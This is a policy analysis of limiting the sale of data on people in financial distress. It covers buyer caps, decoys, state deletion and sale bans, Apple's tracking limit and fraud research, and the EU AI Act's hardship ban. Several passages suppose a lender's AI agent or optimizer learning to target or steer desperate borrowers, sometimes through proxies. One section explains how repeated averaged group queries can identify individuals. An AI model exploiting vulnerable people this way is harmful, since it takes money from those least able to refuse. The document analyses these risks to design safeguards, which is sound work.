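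Capping the number of names a new buyer can get makes false identities less profitable. In the invented example of 2,000 people in distress, contacting them brought in $17.50 per person after the 50-cent cost of each contact. Suppose a swindler must spend $5,000 to set up a shell company that can pass the seller's checks. If the seller lets a new buyer have only 285 names, the swindler loses money on every shell company, even if the names are free. A large bank may want millions of names for honest reasons, so the cap should rise as a buyer builds a clean record, though a patient swindler could build one too.

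For some tasks, an agent only needs answers about groups. A lender deciding where to open a branch might ask how many people in a ZIP code were refused credit last month, but doesn't need their names. Answers about small groups could still identify people, though. The CFPB noted that a ZIP+4 code can cover just one side of a block or a single building.

A minimum group size doesn't stop an agent from learning about one person. Suppose an agent asks how many people in Becky's ZIP code were refused credit, then asks for the count excluding her address, and the answers are 412 and 411. If she lives alone, the agent now knows that Becky was refused. The seller can hide this by adding a random error to each answer. But if the error is typically about 10, an agent can reduce it to about 1 by asking the question in 100 different ways and averaging the answers. Queries about groups therefore need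 a cap, as names do.

Limiting an agent to answers about groups is also not enough to prevent steering. An agent that learns which neighborhoods have the most refusals can send everyone there the same ad, and the people who need money are the most likely to respond. The purpose limit therefore has to cover how the agent uses the answer.

| Control | Already in law | In contracts or company policies | Proposed, withdrawn or struck down |
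|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the buyer | For credit reports | Some lead sellers' own checks, as FTC staff advise | The same duty for every broker |
| Limiting the purpose | For credit reports, with firm offers for prescreened lists | Some aggregators' limits on selling bank details | The CFPB's extension to more brokers, withdrawn in 2025 |
| Limiting resale | For bureaus' mortgage trigger leads | Bans on resale | Separate consent for each seller, struck down in 2025 |
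| Watching use | For companies under certain FTC orders | Decoys, audits and tracking codes | Routine outside audits |
| Rules for AI agents | The general rules above | LiveRamp's limit on who can connect an agent | Named person, query log, volume cap and group answers |

### One request from start to finish

Suppose LenderCo tells an agent to find as many new borrowers as it can. The agent asks a data marketplace for the names, phone numbers and bank details of 50,000 people who were refused credit in the past 30 days.

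The marketplace first asks who is responsible for the agent, and LenderCo names its head of marketing. The marketplace then checks LenderCo's owners, license and legal record, and finds nothing wrong. One of Ideal's shell companies might also have had a clean record, but its owners would not have had one.

Next, the marketplace asks why LenderCo wants the data. LenderCo wants to offer loans, which doesn't require bank details, so the marketplace removes those from the request. The rules for the remaining data depend on its source.

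- A credit bureau may be able to see that someone applied for credit and no new account followed. It can sell LenderCo a list of such people if LenderCo makes each of them a firm offer.
- An aggregator has remnant leads from people whom every lender in a ping tree turned down. FTC staff advise it to sell them only to buyers with a legitimate need for any sensitive data, which LenderCo could probably show.
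- A broker can guess who is likely to have been refused. The federal act generally doesn't apply if the broker sells this guess for marketing and it doesn't come from credit files.

An agent that compares credit bureaus and data brokers on price and paperwork will probably choose a broker. A strict rule for bureaus alone may just send the agent to a worse source. The marketplace should therefore require a firm offer wherever the data comes from.

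If the marketplace uses a bureau's data, it must also leave out people whose only recent application was for a mortgage, unless they have consented or LenderCo has one of the relationships the trigger lead law requires. The marketplace bans LenderCo from passing the list on. It also withholds phone numbers, because the agent would call with an artificial voice and the people on the list haven't agreed to such calls.

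LenderCo is a new customer, so the marketplace starts with 285 names instead of 50,000. It adds 22 decoys and sends the letters itself. Some of the decoys reply and talk with LenderCo's agent. Half of those who reply mention that they are desperate for money, and the other half say they are just comparing prices. The marketplace can then compare the offers and pitches that the two groups receive.

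A thief would probably fail at one of these steps, but LenderCo could pass them all. It is a real lender, it makes the loans it promises, it keeps the list to itself, and its agent might treat every decoy the same. Becky could still get a letter offering her $500 at a cost of $700. To prevent this, the marketplace would have to make the price of the loan part of the permitted purpose, for example by selling the list only for offers below a certain interest rate. If that rate were set too low, some people refused elsewhere would get no offer.

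## Deciding which data may be sold at all

LenderCo's agent could ask for 50,000 people who had been refused credit, since their details were for sale. Lawmakers can shrink this supply of data by letting people tell brokers to delete their records, as California does, or by banning the sale of certain kinds of data, as Maryland, New Jersey and Delaware have done. A ban protects everyone in the state, not just the people who file deletion requests, but it covers only the kinds of data that lawmakers listed, whereas a deletion request can cover almost any data a broker holds.

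### California's deletion platform

California's Delete Act, signed in 2023, created a single website where residents can ask every registered data broker at once to delete their data.

1. By January 31 each year, any company that acted as a data broker in the previous year must register with the state, pay a fee and have an account on the platform.
2. A resident files one verified request, with details such as a phone number and ZIP code that brokers can use to find their records.
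3. At least every 45 days, each broker checks the platform, looks for matching records and deletes them.
4. A broker that leaves a request unprocessed owes $200 a day for that request.

Residents have been able to file requests since January 1, 2026, and brokers have had to process them since August 1. By late February, 242,000 people had signed up and more than 575 brokers had registered, according to Rijo. Those sign-ups represented less than 1% of California's adults, though the platform was only eight weeks old.

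The act covers at least some companies that sell leads. In its guidance for brokers, the California Privacy Protection Agency says that a business must register if, for example, it keeps a database of people's contact details and sells leads to retailers. Lightning Leads, whose name Becky never saw, would probably count as a broker too. SpeedyLoans could argue that it isn't one, because Becky filled in its form and so had a direct relationship with it.

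When they register, brokers must also disclose whether they collect data such as precise location, union membership or reproductive health, and whether they sold any data to a foreign government or a developer of generative AI. The agency's list of examples doesn't include income, debt or refused credit, so an inspector can't rely on the registry to find brokers that sell data about money trouble. The disclosures also wouldn't reveal sales to LenderCo's agent, because LenderCo uses AI but doesn't develop it.

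### What a request removes

The details people give in their requests determine which records a broker can find. Rijo reports that 94% of requests included a phone number, but only 10% included a mobile advertising ID and 3% the ID of an internet-connected television. Few people have ever looked up their advertising ID.

Deletion requests should shrink call lists more than ad segments, because a broker that knows people only by phone number can match up to 94% of requests, compared with about 10% for one that knows them only by advertising ID. The gap is smaller for a broker that keeps both in one file, since it can find the person by phone number and delete the whole record. In February, though, matching every request would still have removed fewer than eight in every 1,000 adults from a call list.

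Deletion is also slow compared with the sale of a loan application. A ping tree sells an application within seconds, and the aggregator may not check the platform for another 45 days. If Becky lived in California and filed a deletion request on the day she applied, it might stop someone from buying her details six months later, but it would not stop the first round of calls.

A deletion request protects people more if they file it earlier, because a broker that has deleted someone's data can't sell new data about them unless they ask it to. But a lead seller could claim that filling in a loan form counts as asking.

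### Brokers that stay off the register

A request reaches only the brokers that have registered. *Why Are Hundreds of Data Brokers not Registering with States?*, a 2025 analysis by the consumer group Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, compared the registers of the four states that then had them and found 750 broker groups in all. Of the companies registered in at least one state, 291 were missing from California's register, 309 from Vermont's, 475 from Oregon's and 524 from Texas's.

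Some of these companies may have had no duty to register, since the states define brokers differently and a company might not sell data about people in all four. The group asked regulators to investigate and did not accuse the companies of breaking the law. Still, the count gives regulators an easy way to look for possible violators, because a company that calls itself a data broker in Vermont will struggle to explain why it isn't one in California.

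Registered brokers don't always comply either. *Regulating Data Brokers in the Age of AI* (2026), a brief from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), reports that most brokers ignored California's disclosure rules, which include a requirement to publish how many privacy requests they receive. Brokers also made filing those requests harder than necessary.

The platform should fix much of the second problem, because residents no longer have to use each broker's own form. The first problem is more worrying, because anyone can check whether a broker has published a number on its website, but outsiders can't see whether it has deleted a record. Stanford HAI published the brief ten days after brokers had to start processing the platform's requests, so it doesn't show how many comply. The regulator could find out by planting decoy records in brokers' files, filing deletion requests for them, and then buying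 the brokers' lists to see whether they are still there.

The fines give brokers a strong reason to process requests and a weaker one to register. At $200 a day for each request, ignoring 1,000 requests for a year would cost a broker $73 million. Failing to register for a year, also at $200 a day, would cost it $73,000 if the regulator charged it with nothing else. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency, SalesIntel, which advertised 54 million mobile numbers, agreed to pay $36,400 for failing to register in 2025, including the $6,600 registration fee it would have owed anyway.

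### Whether people in distress file requests

None of these figures show who files. There are good reasons to doubt that people in distress file as often as others. To file, they have to know that data brokers exist, find the platform and prove where they live, and someone who is about to miss a rent payment has more urgent things to do. Under the Delete Act, brokers keep the data by default, and hardly anyone changes a default, as Wagman pointed out about lenders' consent rules.

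If comfortable people file more often, the lists that remain will contain a larger share of people in distress. Suppose that in the invented population of 100,000, 2% of the 2,000 people in distress file a request, while 10% of everyone else does. The company loses a tenth of its other prospects but keeps 1,960 of the 2,000 people it can most easily exploit. The effect is small but in the wrong direction, with the share in distress rising from 2% to about 2.2% and the average revenue from contacting someone at random rising from 65 cents to 68 cents.

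Debt advisers and hospital social workers could improve this by helping clients file a request at their first appointment. Because 99% of requests include a ZIP code, California could also compare sign-ups in poor and rich areas.

### Three states that restrict sales

A ban applies whether or not anyone files a form. Maryland passed the first broad ban on selling sensitive data in 2024. Oregon, Virginia and Connecticut have since banned the sale of some kinds of sensitive data, according to *New Jersey Bans the Sale of Sensitive Data, Creates Data Broker Registry* (2026), an update from the privacy group EPIC.

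The *Maryland Online Data Privacy Act of 2024* classes data as sensitive if it reveals a person's precise location, race, religion, health, sex life or immigration status, among other things. It covers companies that handle the data of at least 35,000 residents, or 10,000 if they earn more than a fifth of their revenue from selling data. Some of its duties apply only to data processing from April 2026 onward, according to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2024).

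Maryland's act doesn't treat a disclosure as a sale if the consumer directed it. The law firm Hinshaw's *Maryland Legislature Passes Comprehensive Data Privacy Bill* suggests that companies may therefore still be able to get around the ban by obtaining consent. This would help lead generators, whose forms already ask people to agree to share their details.

New Jersey's law is harsher. Lawmakers introduced it on June 28, 2026, and the governor signed it two days later. It bans anyone, however small, from selling sensitive data, and sets a penalty of $50,000 for each record that a broker sells or offers for sale. At LeapLab's price of 50 cents an application, the penalty is 100,000 times the revenue, so even a tiny chance of paying it should deter a seller with assets to lose. It would be less of a deterrent to a seller like Blue Global, which couldn't pay the judgment against it.

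The law also covers "data collectors", companies that gather data from their own customers and sell it to brokers. SpeedyLoans would have trouble claiming that its direct relationship with Becky exempted it.

Delaware's governor signed a third approach into law on September 2, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. A company may sell sensitive data only if the sale is strictly necessary for a product or service the person requested. It must also give clear notice, get consent and keep a record of that consent for five years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act*. Because consent alone isn't enough, it is much harder to justify a sale with a box ticked on a loan form.

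### Objections and delays

The strongest complaint about New Jersey's law is that it defines a sale too broadly. As Brandmeyer explains in *Data Brokers & Beyond*, the definition lacks the usual exception for disclosures needed to provide something the consumer requested. If a borrower in Newark asks a website to find them a loan, and the website is paid for passing their bank details to an honest lender, that could be an illegal sale. Delaware's exception for necessary sales avoids this problem.

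The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected to Delaware's version too. Its *Comments on Delaware Privacy Letter HB380* argued that the "strictly necessary" test was complex and burdensome, and that companies might learn only afterward that a transfer had counted as a sale. Some transfers will be hard to classify, but loan applications are among the easier ones because only a lender needs the applicant's bank details.

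Political data companies object to New Jersey's registration fees, which range from $5,000 to $1.5 million a year depending on how many residents' data a company holds. One supplier of voter data told Greenwood (2026, *'It Would Cost Us Millions'*) that it might have to drop the state from its files. The industry's trade association said it wanted a better balance between privacy and free speech.

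The fees are high compared with what marketing data used to earn. Based on the FTC's figures for 2012, five brokers' marketing products would have had total sales of very roughly $6 million in a state the size of New Jersey, while five brokers paying the top rate would owe $7.5 million. The sales figures are old and leave out the brokers' other products, but they suggest that the fees could drive some brokers out of the state whatever kind of data they sell.

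A determined seller could avoid most of the cost by splitting its data among several companies. A broker with data on 4.6 million residents would pay $1.5 million. If it split the data evenly among twelve companies, the number ITMedia traded through, each would pay $10,000, for a total of $120,000, unless the regulator treated them as one business.

New Jersey isn't enforcing much of this yet. The law firm WilmerHale's *New Jersey Enacts Law Establishing Data Broker Registration Regime* (2026) reports that an unnamed official said the state would not enforce the law until legislators fixed certain defects. The regulator expects to open registration in April 2027 and has promised guidance on the sales ban (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026, *Update on New Jersey's New Data Broker Rule*). In December 2026 a state Senate committee advanced a bill to amend the law, but critics said the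 bill itself needed fixing (Biryukov, 2026, *NJ lawmakers' bid to fix law targeting data brokers needs its own fix*).

### Testing the laws on three records

How much these laws help people short of money depends on which data counts as sensitive. Three records show the differences. The first is a loan application that every lender refused, which includes the applicant's bank account and Social Security numbers. The second is a broker's inference, drawn from other data, that someone belongs in a "struggling household" segment (a name invented for this example). The third is a phone's record of a visit to a pawnshop.

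| Law | Refused loan application | "Struggling household" segment | Pawnshop visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, deletion | Only if the person files | Only if the person files | Only if the person files |
| Maryland, ban | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| New Jersey, ban | Bank details covered, refusal unclear | Unclear | Covered |
| Delaware, strict conditions from 2027 | Bank details and Social Security number covered, refusal probably not | Probably not covered | Covered |

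Maryland's definition of sensitive data has no financial category, so the ban doesn't stop a broker from selling the refused application, including its bank details. New Jersey's definition covers "financial information, which shall include" account and card numbers, together with any code needed to access the account. Delaware's covers financial account information and government-issued identification numbers.

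A seller in New Jersey or Delaware could respond by deleting those numbers and selling the rest. The buyer would get a name, a phone number and the fact that this person failed to get a payday loan last week. Ideal Financial couldn't have charged anyone's bank account with that information, so these two laws should make theft harder. But a lender or debt relief company would still have enough to steer the applicant.

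Whether New Jersey's ban covers a loan refusal depends on how the words "shall include" are read. If account numbers are just one example of financial information, the ban probably covers both the refusal and the "struggling household" label, but if they are the whole category, it covers neither. Companies have complained that the ban is unclear, and the regulator said it would consider those complaints, according to Law360's *NJ Delays Registry Aspect Of Newly Enacted Data Broker Law*. Its guidance could settle how to read those words, which is the most important question in the law for people short of money.

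Delaware's law explicitly covers inferences, but only those that reveal something in one of its listed categories of sensitive data. A guess that someone has depression qualifies. Being poor isn't a listed category, so the law probably doesn't treat the "struggling household" segment, or a guess that someone can't pay the rent, as sensitive.

Some real segments might be covered for other reasons. "Timeless Traditions" described immigrants with below-average incomes, so it could count as data about national origin or immigration status. The broker could probably avoid this coverage by dropping immigration from the criteria and keeping the low incomes.

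The pawnshop visit gets the most protection, because all three states treat precise location as sensitive. Maryland and New Jersey count location data as precise if it places someone within a radius of 1,750 feet, about a third of a mile. That definition would cover practices like one in the California regulator's guidance, in which a broker uses code in mobile apps to match people to shops within 500 feet and sells the shops lists of people who have been nearby.

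A broker could still try to replace the location with a label such as "visits pawnshops", which gives a lender the information it wants without revealing which pawnshop or when. The New Jersey Legislature's *Assembly, No. 5328* (2026), as introduced, defined precise location as information that "directly identifies the specific location of an individual", and a broker would argue that the label doesn't do that. A regulator could answer that argument better under Delaware's rule on inferences. Neither the New Jersey definition nor the Delaware rule helps if the pawnshop sells its own customer list, because that list doesn't come from tracking phones.

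### Exemptions and public records

Exemptions matter almost as much as definitions. Maryland and New Jersey exempt financial institutions covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial privacy law. Payday lenders generally fall under that law, so a lender may be free to sell an application it refused, even if a broker is not. Lead generators could argue that arranging loans makes them financial institutions too. Delaware has replaced its blanket exemption with narrower ones for banking, insurance and investment.

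Government records are another gap. New Jersey's bill excludes them from personal data, so a broker could use court filings to compile a list of people sued over unpaid debts. Maryland's act goes further and also treats as public any information obtained from someone to whom the consumer disclosed it, unless the consumer restricted it to a specific audience. A buyer of leads could try to rely on this provision, since the loan applicant did disclose the details to a website. If the website promised to share them only with lenders, that would be a good argument against the buyer.

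The bans work much better for lists of sick people. In Maryland or New Jersey, Datamasters couldn't sell the names of people with Alzheimer's disease just by registering as a broker, as it could in California. But none of the three laws lists old age or a habit of answering scam letters as sensitive, so they mostly wouldn't have covered Epsilon's predictions.

Some of Delaware's other new duties apply to any personal data, so they cover the "struggling household" segment even if the ban doesn't. Residents can ask to see inferences about themselves and can usually get a list of the companies that received their data. Before disclosing data to another company, the seller must check that company's policies and sign a contract limiting what the company does with the data. New Jersey already required companies that sell personal data to assess the risks in writing and show the assessment to the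 regulator on request. An inspector could use these documents to find out who bought a segment and why the seller thought the sale was safe.

### European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation depends less on the list of sensitive categories, because a company needs a legal basis to use any personal data, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the person's own interests don't outweigh. Money trouble isn't among the categories with extra protection either, but a broker would still need a legal basis to put someone in a "struggling household" segment, and that person could object to the use of their data for direct marketing.

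This has changed how some brokers behave but hasn't ended the trade. Rijo reports that Oracle stopped selling other companies' data for ad targeting in Europe after class actions in Britain and the Netherlands accused it of breaking the regulation. But in June 2026, Acxiom began selling segments based on where people live through The Trade Desk in Britain and Germany. Advertisers can still use such segments to direct expensive loan offers to poor neighborhoods.

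### Covering money trouble

States could close the main gap by borrowing from Maryland's definition of health data, which covers personal data that a company "uses to identify a consumer's physical or mental health status". A similar clause for financial hardship would cover the refused application, the segment and the pawnshop label, because sellers market all three as ways to find people who need money. The clause would apply regardless of which records the broker started from or what it called the list.

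Like the firm offer rule, such a ban would shut out debt charities. It would also stop a discount grocer from using the list to choose where to send coupons. Lawmakers could exempt offers that cost the recipient nothing, which would help the charities but not the grocer. Lenders would still have prescreened lists from credit bureaus. These drawbacks seem acceptable in exchange for keeping lists of desperate people away from everyone else.

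The clause would be weakest against an optimizer. A broker that sells data on prepaid phones isn't using it to identify hardship, even if the buyer's software learns to use the data as a proxy for hardship. Lawmakers could ban the sale of any data that tests show can pick out people in distress, but they would have to decide how strong the link must be. In the invented example, about 11% of prepaid phone owners were in distress, compared with 2% of the whole population. A rule that banned data with a much weaker link than that could also ban the sale of ZIP codes.

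## Measuring whether a control reduces harm

Most of these state laws are too new for anyone to know whether they protect people. The best evidence so far comes from a change Apple made to its phones in 2021, which reduced the personal data in circulation and let economists see how fraud changed.

### Apple's limit on tracking

Since April 26, 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask permission to read the phone's advertising ID, which brokers and ad companies use to match records from different apps. If the user does nothing, the app doesn't get the ID. By March 2022, 17% of iPhone users had agreed. The change didn't apply to Android phones.

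Bian, Pagel and colleagues (2023), in *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud*, used this difference to test whether less tracking leads to less fraud. In the latest version, from August 2025, they estimated the share of iPhones in each US ZIP code from data on phones that visited local shops. They also counted residents' complaints to the CFPB from January 2019 to June 2022.

iPhone owners tend to be richer and better educated than other people, so places with many iPhones may always produce a different number of complaints. Bian and colleagues therefore compared how complaints changed in ZIP codes within the same county. Suppose two ZIP codes each had 100 complaints a year before Apple's change, and iPhones made up 40% of phones in one and 50% in the other. Afterward, the first has 120 complaints and the second has 113. Complaints rose in both places, but the second has about 6% fewer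 than it would have had if it had kept pace with the first. This is roughly what the researchers found: 10 percentage points more iPhones went with 6.1% fewer complaints.

The comparison works only if complaints in places with more and fewer iPhones would have followed the same trend without Apple's change. They had followed similar paths before April 2021, and the gap appeared within two months. The researchers also worried that fraud involving pandemic relief payments had hit places with fewer iPhones harder. They reran the analysis as if Apple's change had happened when the payments went out in 2020, and found no drop. But when they adjusted for differences in age, income, education and unemployment, the drop after Apple's actual change shrank by up to half, which would leave it at about 3%.

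Earlier versions of the study gave different figures. Bian, Pagel and Tang (2023) put the drop at 2.63%, and Bian and colleagues (2024) put it at 13.3%. All three versions found fewer complaints where there were more iPhones, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

The researchers estimate that Apple's change saved people about $274 million a year. This figure doesn't use the 6.1%. It rests on a broader FTC database, in which complaints that reported a loss fell by 1.1% for every 10 points of iPhone share. iPhones make up about half of US phones, 83% of their users refused tracking, and people reported losing $6 billion in 2021, so the calculation is

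1.1% × 5 × 83% × $6 billion ≈ $274 million.

The calculation probably shouldn't include the 83%, because the 1.1% already describes iPhone users as a whole, including those who allowed tracking. Without it, the saving would be about $330 million. The margin of error on the 1.1% runs from a rise of 0.2% to a fall of 2.5%, so the saving could be nothing or more than twice the published figure. Many victims also never report their losses. *Capturing Adults' Familiarity With Financial Fraud* (Başaran Şahin, Valdes and colleagues, 2026) cites $12.8 billion in losses for 2024 and an estimate that the true total could be as high as $196 billion. If unreported fraud fell at the same rate, the saving could be up to 15 times as large.

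It is less clear how thieves had been getting the data. After Apple's change, companies with phone apps became much less likely to suffer data breaches and similar incidents than companies without apps, relative to before. On criminal forums, posts about Apple devices fell by more than 30% compared with posts about drugs, weapons and human trafficking. Both results suggest that thieves had less to steal. Bian and colleagues cite the Ideal Financial and Epsilon cases as fraud that relied on purchased data, but they can't separate data that brokers sold from data that hackers took. A rule that only stops brokers from selling to thieves might therefore prevent less fraud than Apple's change did.

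### The repeal of broadband privacy rules

If less tracking reduces fraud, more tracking should increase it. In 2016 the FCC adopted rules requiring internet providers to get customers' consent before using or sharing data such as browsing history for advertising. Congress repealed the rules in March 2017, before they took full effect.

Bian and colleagues measured each area's exposure, meaning how much it relied on providers that collected many kinds of data. After the repeal, complaints in more exposed areas rose by 3.9% to 5.7% for each standard deviation of exposure, compared with less exposed areas. Before the repeal, complaints in the two groups had not been diverging.

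This supports the Apple result, because neither the pandemic nor something particular to iPhone owners could explain both. But it is weaker evidence, partly because the repeal removed a threat of stricter rules rather than rules that providers were already following. The researchers also used the privacy labels on providers' iPhone apps to measure how much data each provider collected, and Apple introduced those labels only in December 2020. A provider that collected a lot of data by then may not have done so in 2017.

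### Fraud and lawful offers

Apple's change reduced complaints about credit reports by 5.5% and complaints about debt collection by 5.7% for every 10 percentage points of iPhone share. Both kinds of complaints often involve stolen identities or debts the person doesn't owe. Complaints about mortgages and student loans didn't change significantly.

Complaints about mortgages and student loans seldom involve misused data, so a similar fall in them would have suggested that something other than tracking was responsible. There was no such fall, which also means the study provides no evidence that less tracking protects people from bad offers by lawful companies.

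It doesn't show that less tracking fails to protect them, either. Someone who accepts an expensive loan may never complain, because they blame themselves or don't know that a cheaper one was available. Becky overpaid, but nobody stole her data or charged her for a debt she didn't owe. Apple's change also wouldn't have kept her details out of the ping tree, because she typed them into a form.

### What the limit cost

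Apple's change also hurt honest companies. In *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms*, Aridor, Che and colleagues (2025) found that people clicked 37% less often on the Meta ads that depended most on tracking. Online shops that relied heavily on Meta lost 8% to 40% of their revenue relative to shops that relied on it less, depending on how the researchers measured the loss.

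Small shops suffered most. They got about 60% of their traffic from these ads, compared with 30% for large shops, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Barred From Stalking Us Across the Internet, Returns for Some Advertisers Plummet*. If someone saw an ad for a dog toy on Instagram and bought the toy on another site, Meta could no longer connect the purchase to the ad, so it was worse at finding other dog owners.

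Websites that sell ad space also lose money when they can't track users. *The Economic Value of User Tracking for Publishers* (2023) found an average loss of 18% to 23% for publishers in the European Union.

These losses can't be compared directly with the $274 million saving, because Aridor and colleagues compared shops with each other, and some customers presumably bought from a rival. But the costs could easily exceed the saving. If small shops make 10 cents of profit on each dollar of sales, permanently losing about $2.7 billion in sales would cancel it out. A narrower control, such as a ban on selling data about financial hardship, should cost much less because it wouldn't restrict data about dog owners.

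Advertisers also shifted some spending from Meta to Google, which holds more of its own data and can still follow people across its search engine, YouTube and Maps without using Apple's advertising ID. *Tracking-Based Advertising After Apple's App Tracking Transparency* warns that privacy measures by private companies may reduce competition.

Meta can still see what people do within Facebook and Instagram, including who clicks on scam ads. Limits on data passing between companies do little to stop a company from finding vulnerable people among its own users.

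### Regulating the offer instead

Another approach is to restrict what companies may offer rather than what data they may use. A cap on interest rates, for example, limits the harm whether the lender found the borrower through a broker, a chatbot or a billboard.

US law caps most loans to active-duty service members at 36% a year. At that rate, LenderCo would earn $45 on Becky's loan, less than the price of her application, so a cap would also shrink the market for leads.

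But a cap wouldn't necessarily make the lender less interested in people in distress. Suppose it cuts the profit on each sale in the invented population from $300 to $20. Contacting someone in distress still brings in $1.20 on average, while contacting anyone else brings in 2 cents. If each contact costs 5 cents, the lender makes money only by contacting people in distress, so it needs the data more than before. Without the data, it would contact nobody. Borrowers would lose out if the capped loan is a good one, so a strict cap weakens the case for also withholding the data from lenders.

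Some lenders, like those at the top of T3's ping tree, claim to be exempt from interest rate caps, and the caps don't limit tuition fees or what fake psychics charge. A low cap can also end some lending, and economists disagree about whether payday borrowers would be better off without it.

An advertising platform can also refuse the offer. In July 2016 Google stopped accepting ads for loans due within 60 days and, in the United States, for loans with annual rates of 36% or more. If SpeedyLoans had followed this policy, Becky would not have seen its ad. A less honest website could advertise "help with bills" without mentioning a loan, or buy ads elsewhere. The ban's effect is hard to measure because Google introduced it everywhere at once. If Google had started the ban in half the states, researchers could have compared them with the rest.

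Rules about offers suit lenders like LenderCo, which want to stay in business and have a price that a regulator can check. These rules would have done little about Ideal Financial, which charged people without making them an offer. Limits on data are more useful against such a company, and the Apple study's evidence also concerns fraud.

### Europe's ban on exploiting hardship

The European Union's AI Act regulates how a company uses an AI system to sell, rather than the data or the price. Under one of its bans, a practice is illegal if it meets four conditions:

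1. A company sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system exploits a vulnerability due to someone's age, disability or specific social or economic situation.
3. The aim or effect is to materially distort that person's behavior.
4. This causes significant harm to them or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The company doesn't have to intend the distortion, which matters because an optimizer can learn to exploit people without anyone asking it to. In the Commission's interpretation, published in 2025 as *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, over-indebtedness and temporary unemployment can count as economic situations. One of its examples of a banned practice is an algorithm that targets ads for "predatory financial products" at people in low-income postcodes who are in dire financial trouble. LenderCo's agent might do something similar.

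The guidelines are less clear about proxies. They count the use of a postcode that closely tracks poverty as targeting, but they exclude systems that rely on broad facts such as the brand of someone's phone or the size of their city, even if these correlate with income. A company whose optimizer relied on whether people had prepaid phones could argue that this is a broad fact like phone brand, even if most of its buyers were in distress.

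A system that harms poor people only because of biased training data doesn't automatically break the ban. However, a company that knows its system unlawfully discriminates against them and that serious harm is likely has to correct it. A company might therefore decide it's safer not to test its optimizer. The guidelines partly address this, because they also take into account what harm the company could reasonably have foreseen.

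The ban doesn't protect some of the people that sales systems exploit. The guidelines exclude loneliness and personal grievances because anyone can experience them, although a separate ban on manipulation may apply. An assistant that used a customer's anxiety to sell them something might fall outside the ban for the same reason. The ban also doesn't cover a broker that sells a list without using AI.

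The ban has applied since February 2025, but authorities could not enforce it until August 2, 2026. They can now fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover and order it to correct or withdraw a system, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Commission's AI Office covers systems built into the largest online platforms and systems from companies that also supply the underlying general-purpose model, while national authorities cover most others. National authorities would therefore usually deal with a lender's own agent.

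Many countries were not ready to do this. They had to name their authorities by August 2025, but in March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27 member states, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). In the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), published in May, member states said they had too little practical experience to judge whether the bans worked.

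*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that national representatives shared their experience with the banned practices at a meeting on November 18. But the act's first enforcement test, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), concerned safety incidents at AI companies, not the treatment of vulnerable customers. It is too early to tell whether the ban will change what lenders do.

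### What to record before a control starts

Regulators could learn much more from the next control if they started collecting data before it took effect. Delaware's limits on selling sensitive data, for example, take effect on January 1, 2027. Old complaints will still be on file after that date, but decoys can show how the market worked before the limits only if someone plants them before then.

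Delaware should record each kind of harm separately, along with what the control costs.

| What might change | What to record beforehand |
|---|---|
| Theft | Unauthorized charges that banks reversed, and losses that people reported |
| Steering to expensive lenders | The price each decoy is offered, and the cheapest loan available to someone with the same profile |
| Loans that leave people worse off | Borrowers' overdue bills and repeat loans six months later |
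| Access to data | Which lists of people in distress are for sale, from whom and at what price |
| Costs to honest organizations | Small firms' sales and ad spending, and how many people debt charities reach |

Complaints are the cheapest of these measures to collect, but they can mislead. Earlier research by Raval found that people in mostly Black ZIP codes were about half as likely to complain after a fraud. When Bian, Raval and colleagues adjusted the Apple study's estimate for such differences, the drop grew from 6.1% to 6.9%. Publicity about a new law can also prompt more people to complain, so a rise in complaints doesn't prove that the law failed.

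Delaware also has too few people for complaints to show much in the first year. In the Apple study, ZIP codes averaged about 5 complaints a month for every 100,000 residents. At that rate, Delaware's roughly one million people would file about 600 a year. Chance alone could easily move that total by up to 11% from one year to the next, which would hide a drop of 6%. California, with about 39 million people, would have more than 23,000 complaints, and chance would seldom move the total by more than 2%. People now file more complaints than they did then, which helps, but a small state still needs decoys and surveys.

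The regulator should also publish in advance how large a change it would treat as a success. Otherwise, it could look through dozens of measures afterward and announce the one that improved.

### Which groups to compare

A simple comparison of 2026 with 2027 would mix the law's effect with everything else that changed, such as unemployment or a new kind of scam. Delaware could instead compare itself with nearby parts of Pennsylvania, which isn't on EPIC's list of states that ban such sales. The law's estimated effect would be

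(change in Delaware) − (change in Pennsylvania).

If unauthorized charges rose by 2% in Delaware and by 10% in Pennsylvania, the estimated effect would be a reduction of 8 percentage points. Maryland and New Jersey would be worse comparison states because they have passed their own bans.

Within each state, the regulator should also compare people in distress with people who aren't. If only Delaware residents who weren't in distress received fewer expensive offers, the state's average would improve, but the people who most needed protection would get no help. The regulator should track an outcome the law shouldn't affect, as the Apple study did with mortgage complaints. If that outcome falls too, something other than the law may explain the drop in expensive offers.

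Deletion requests need a different design, because people who file may differ from those who don't. California could ask debt advisers to offer a randomly chosen half of their clients help with filing a request, then count the unwanted calls and sales offers that both halves receive. Suppose this raises the share who file by 20 percentage points, and the clients offered help receive one fewer call a month on average. If the offer affected only the clients who filed because of it, those clients avoided an average of about five calls a month each (1 ÷ 0.20). The trial would cost little, because the advisers already meet these clients.

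An inspector testing a company's own optimizer can get clearer results by applying the control to randomly chosen customers. The inspector should count loans and fees as well as contacts, because the optimizer may still find vulnerable people through other data after a field is removed.

### Signs that sellers have found another route

Bian and colleagues noted in 2023 that after Apple's change, the ad industry moved from phone IDs to email addresses as its main way of linking people's records. A regulator that counted only phone IDs would have overestimated how much the change reduced tracking. Similarly, after a ban on hardship data, brokers could sell more lists that don't mention hardship but reach the same people. An inspector can check for this by buying the new lists and measuring how many people on the old lists also appear on them.

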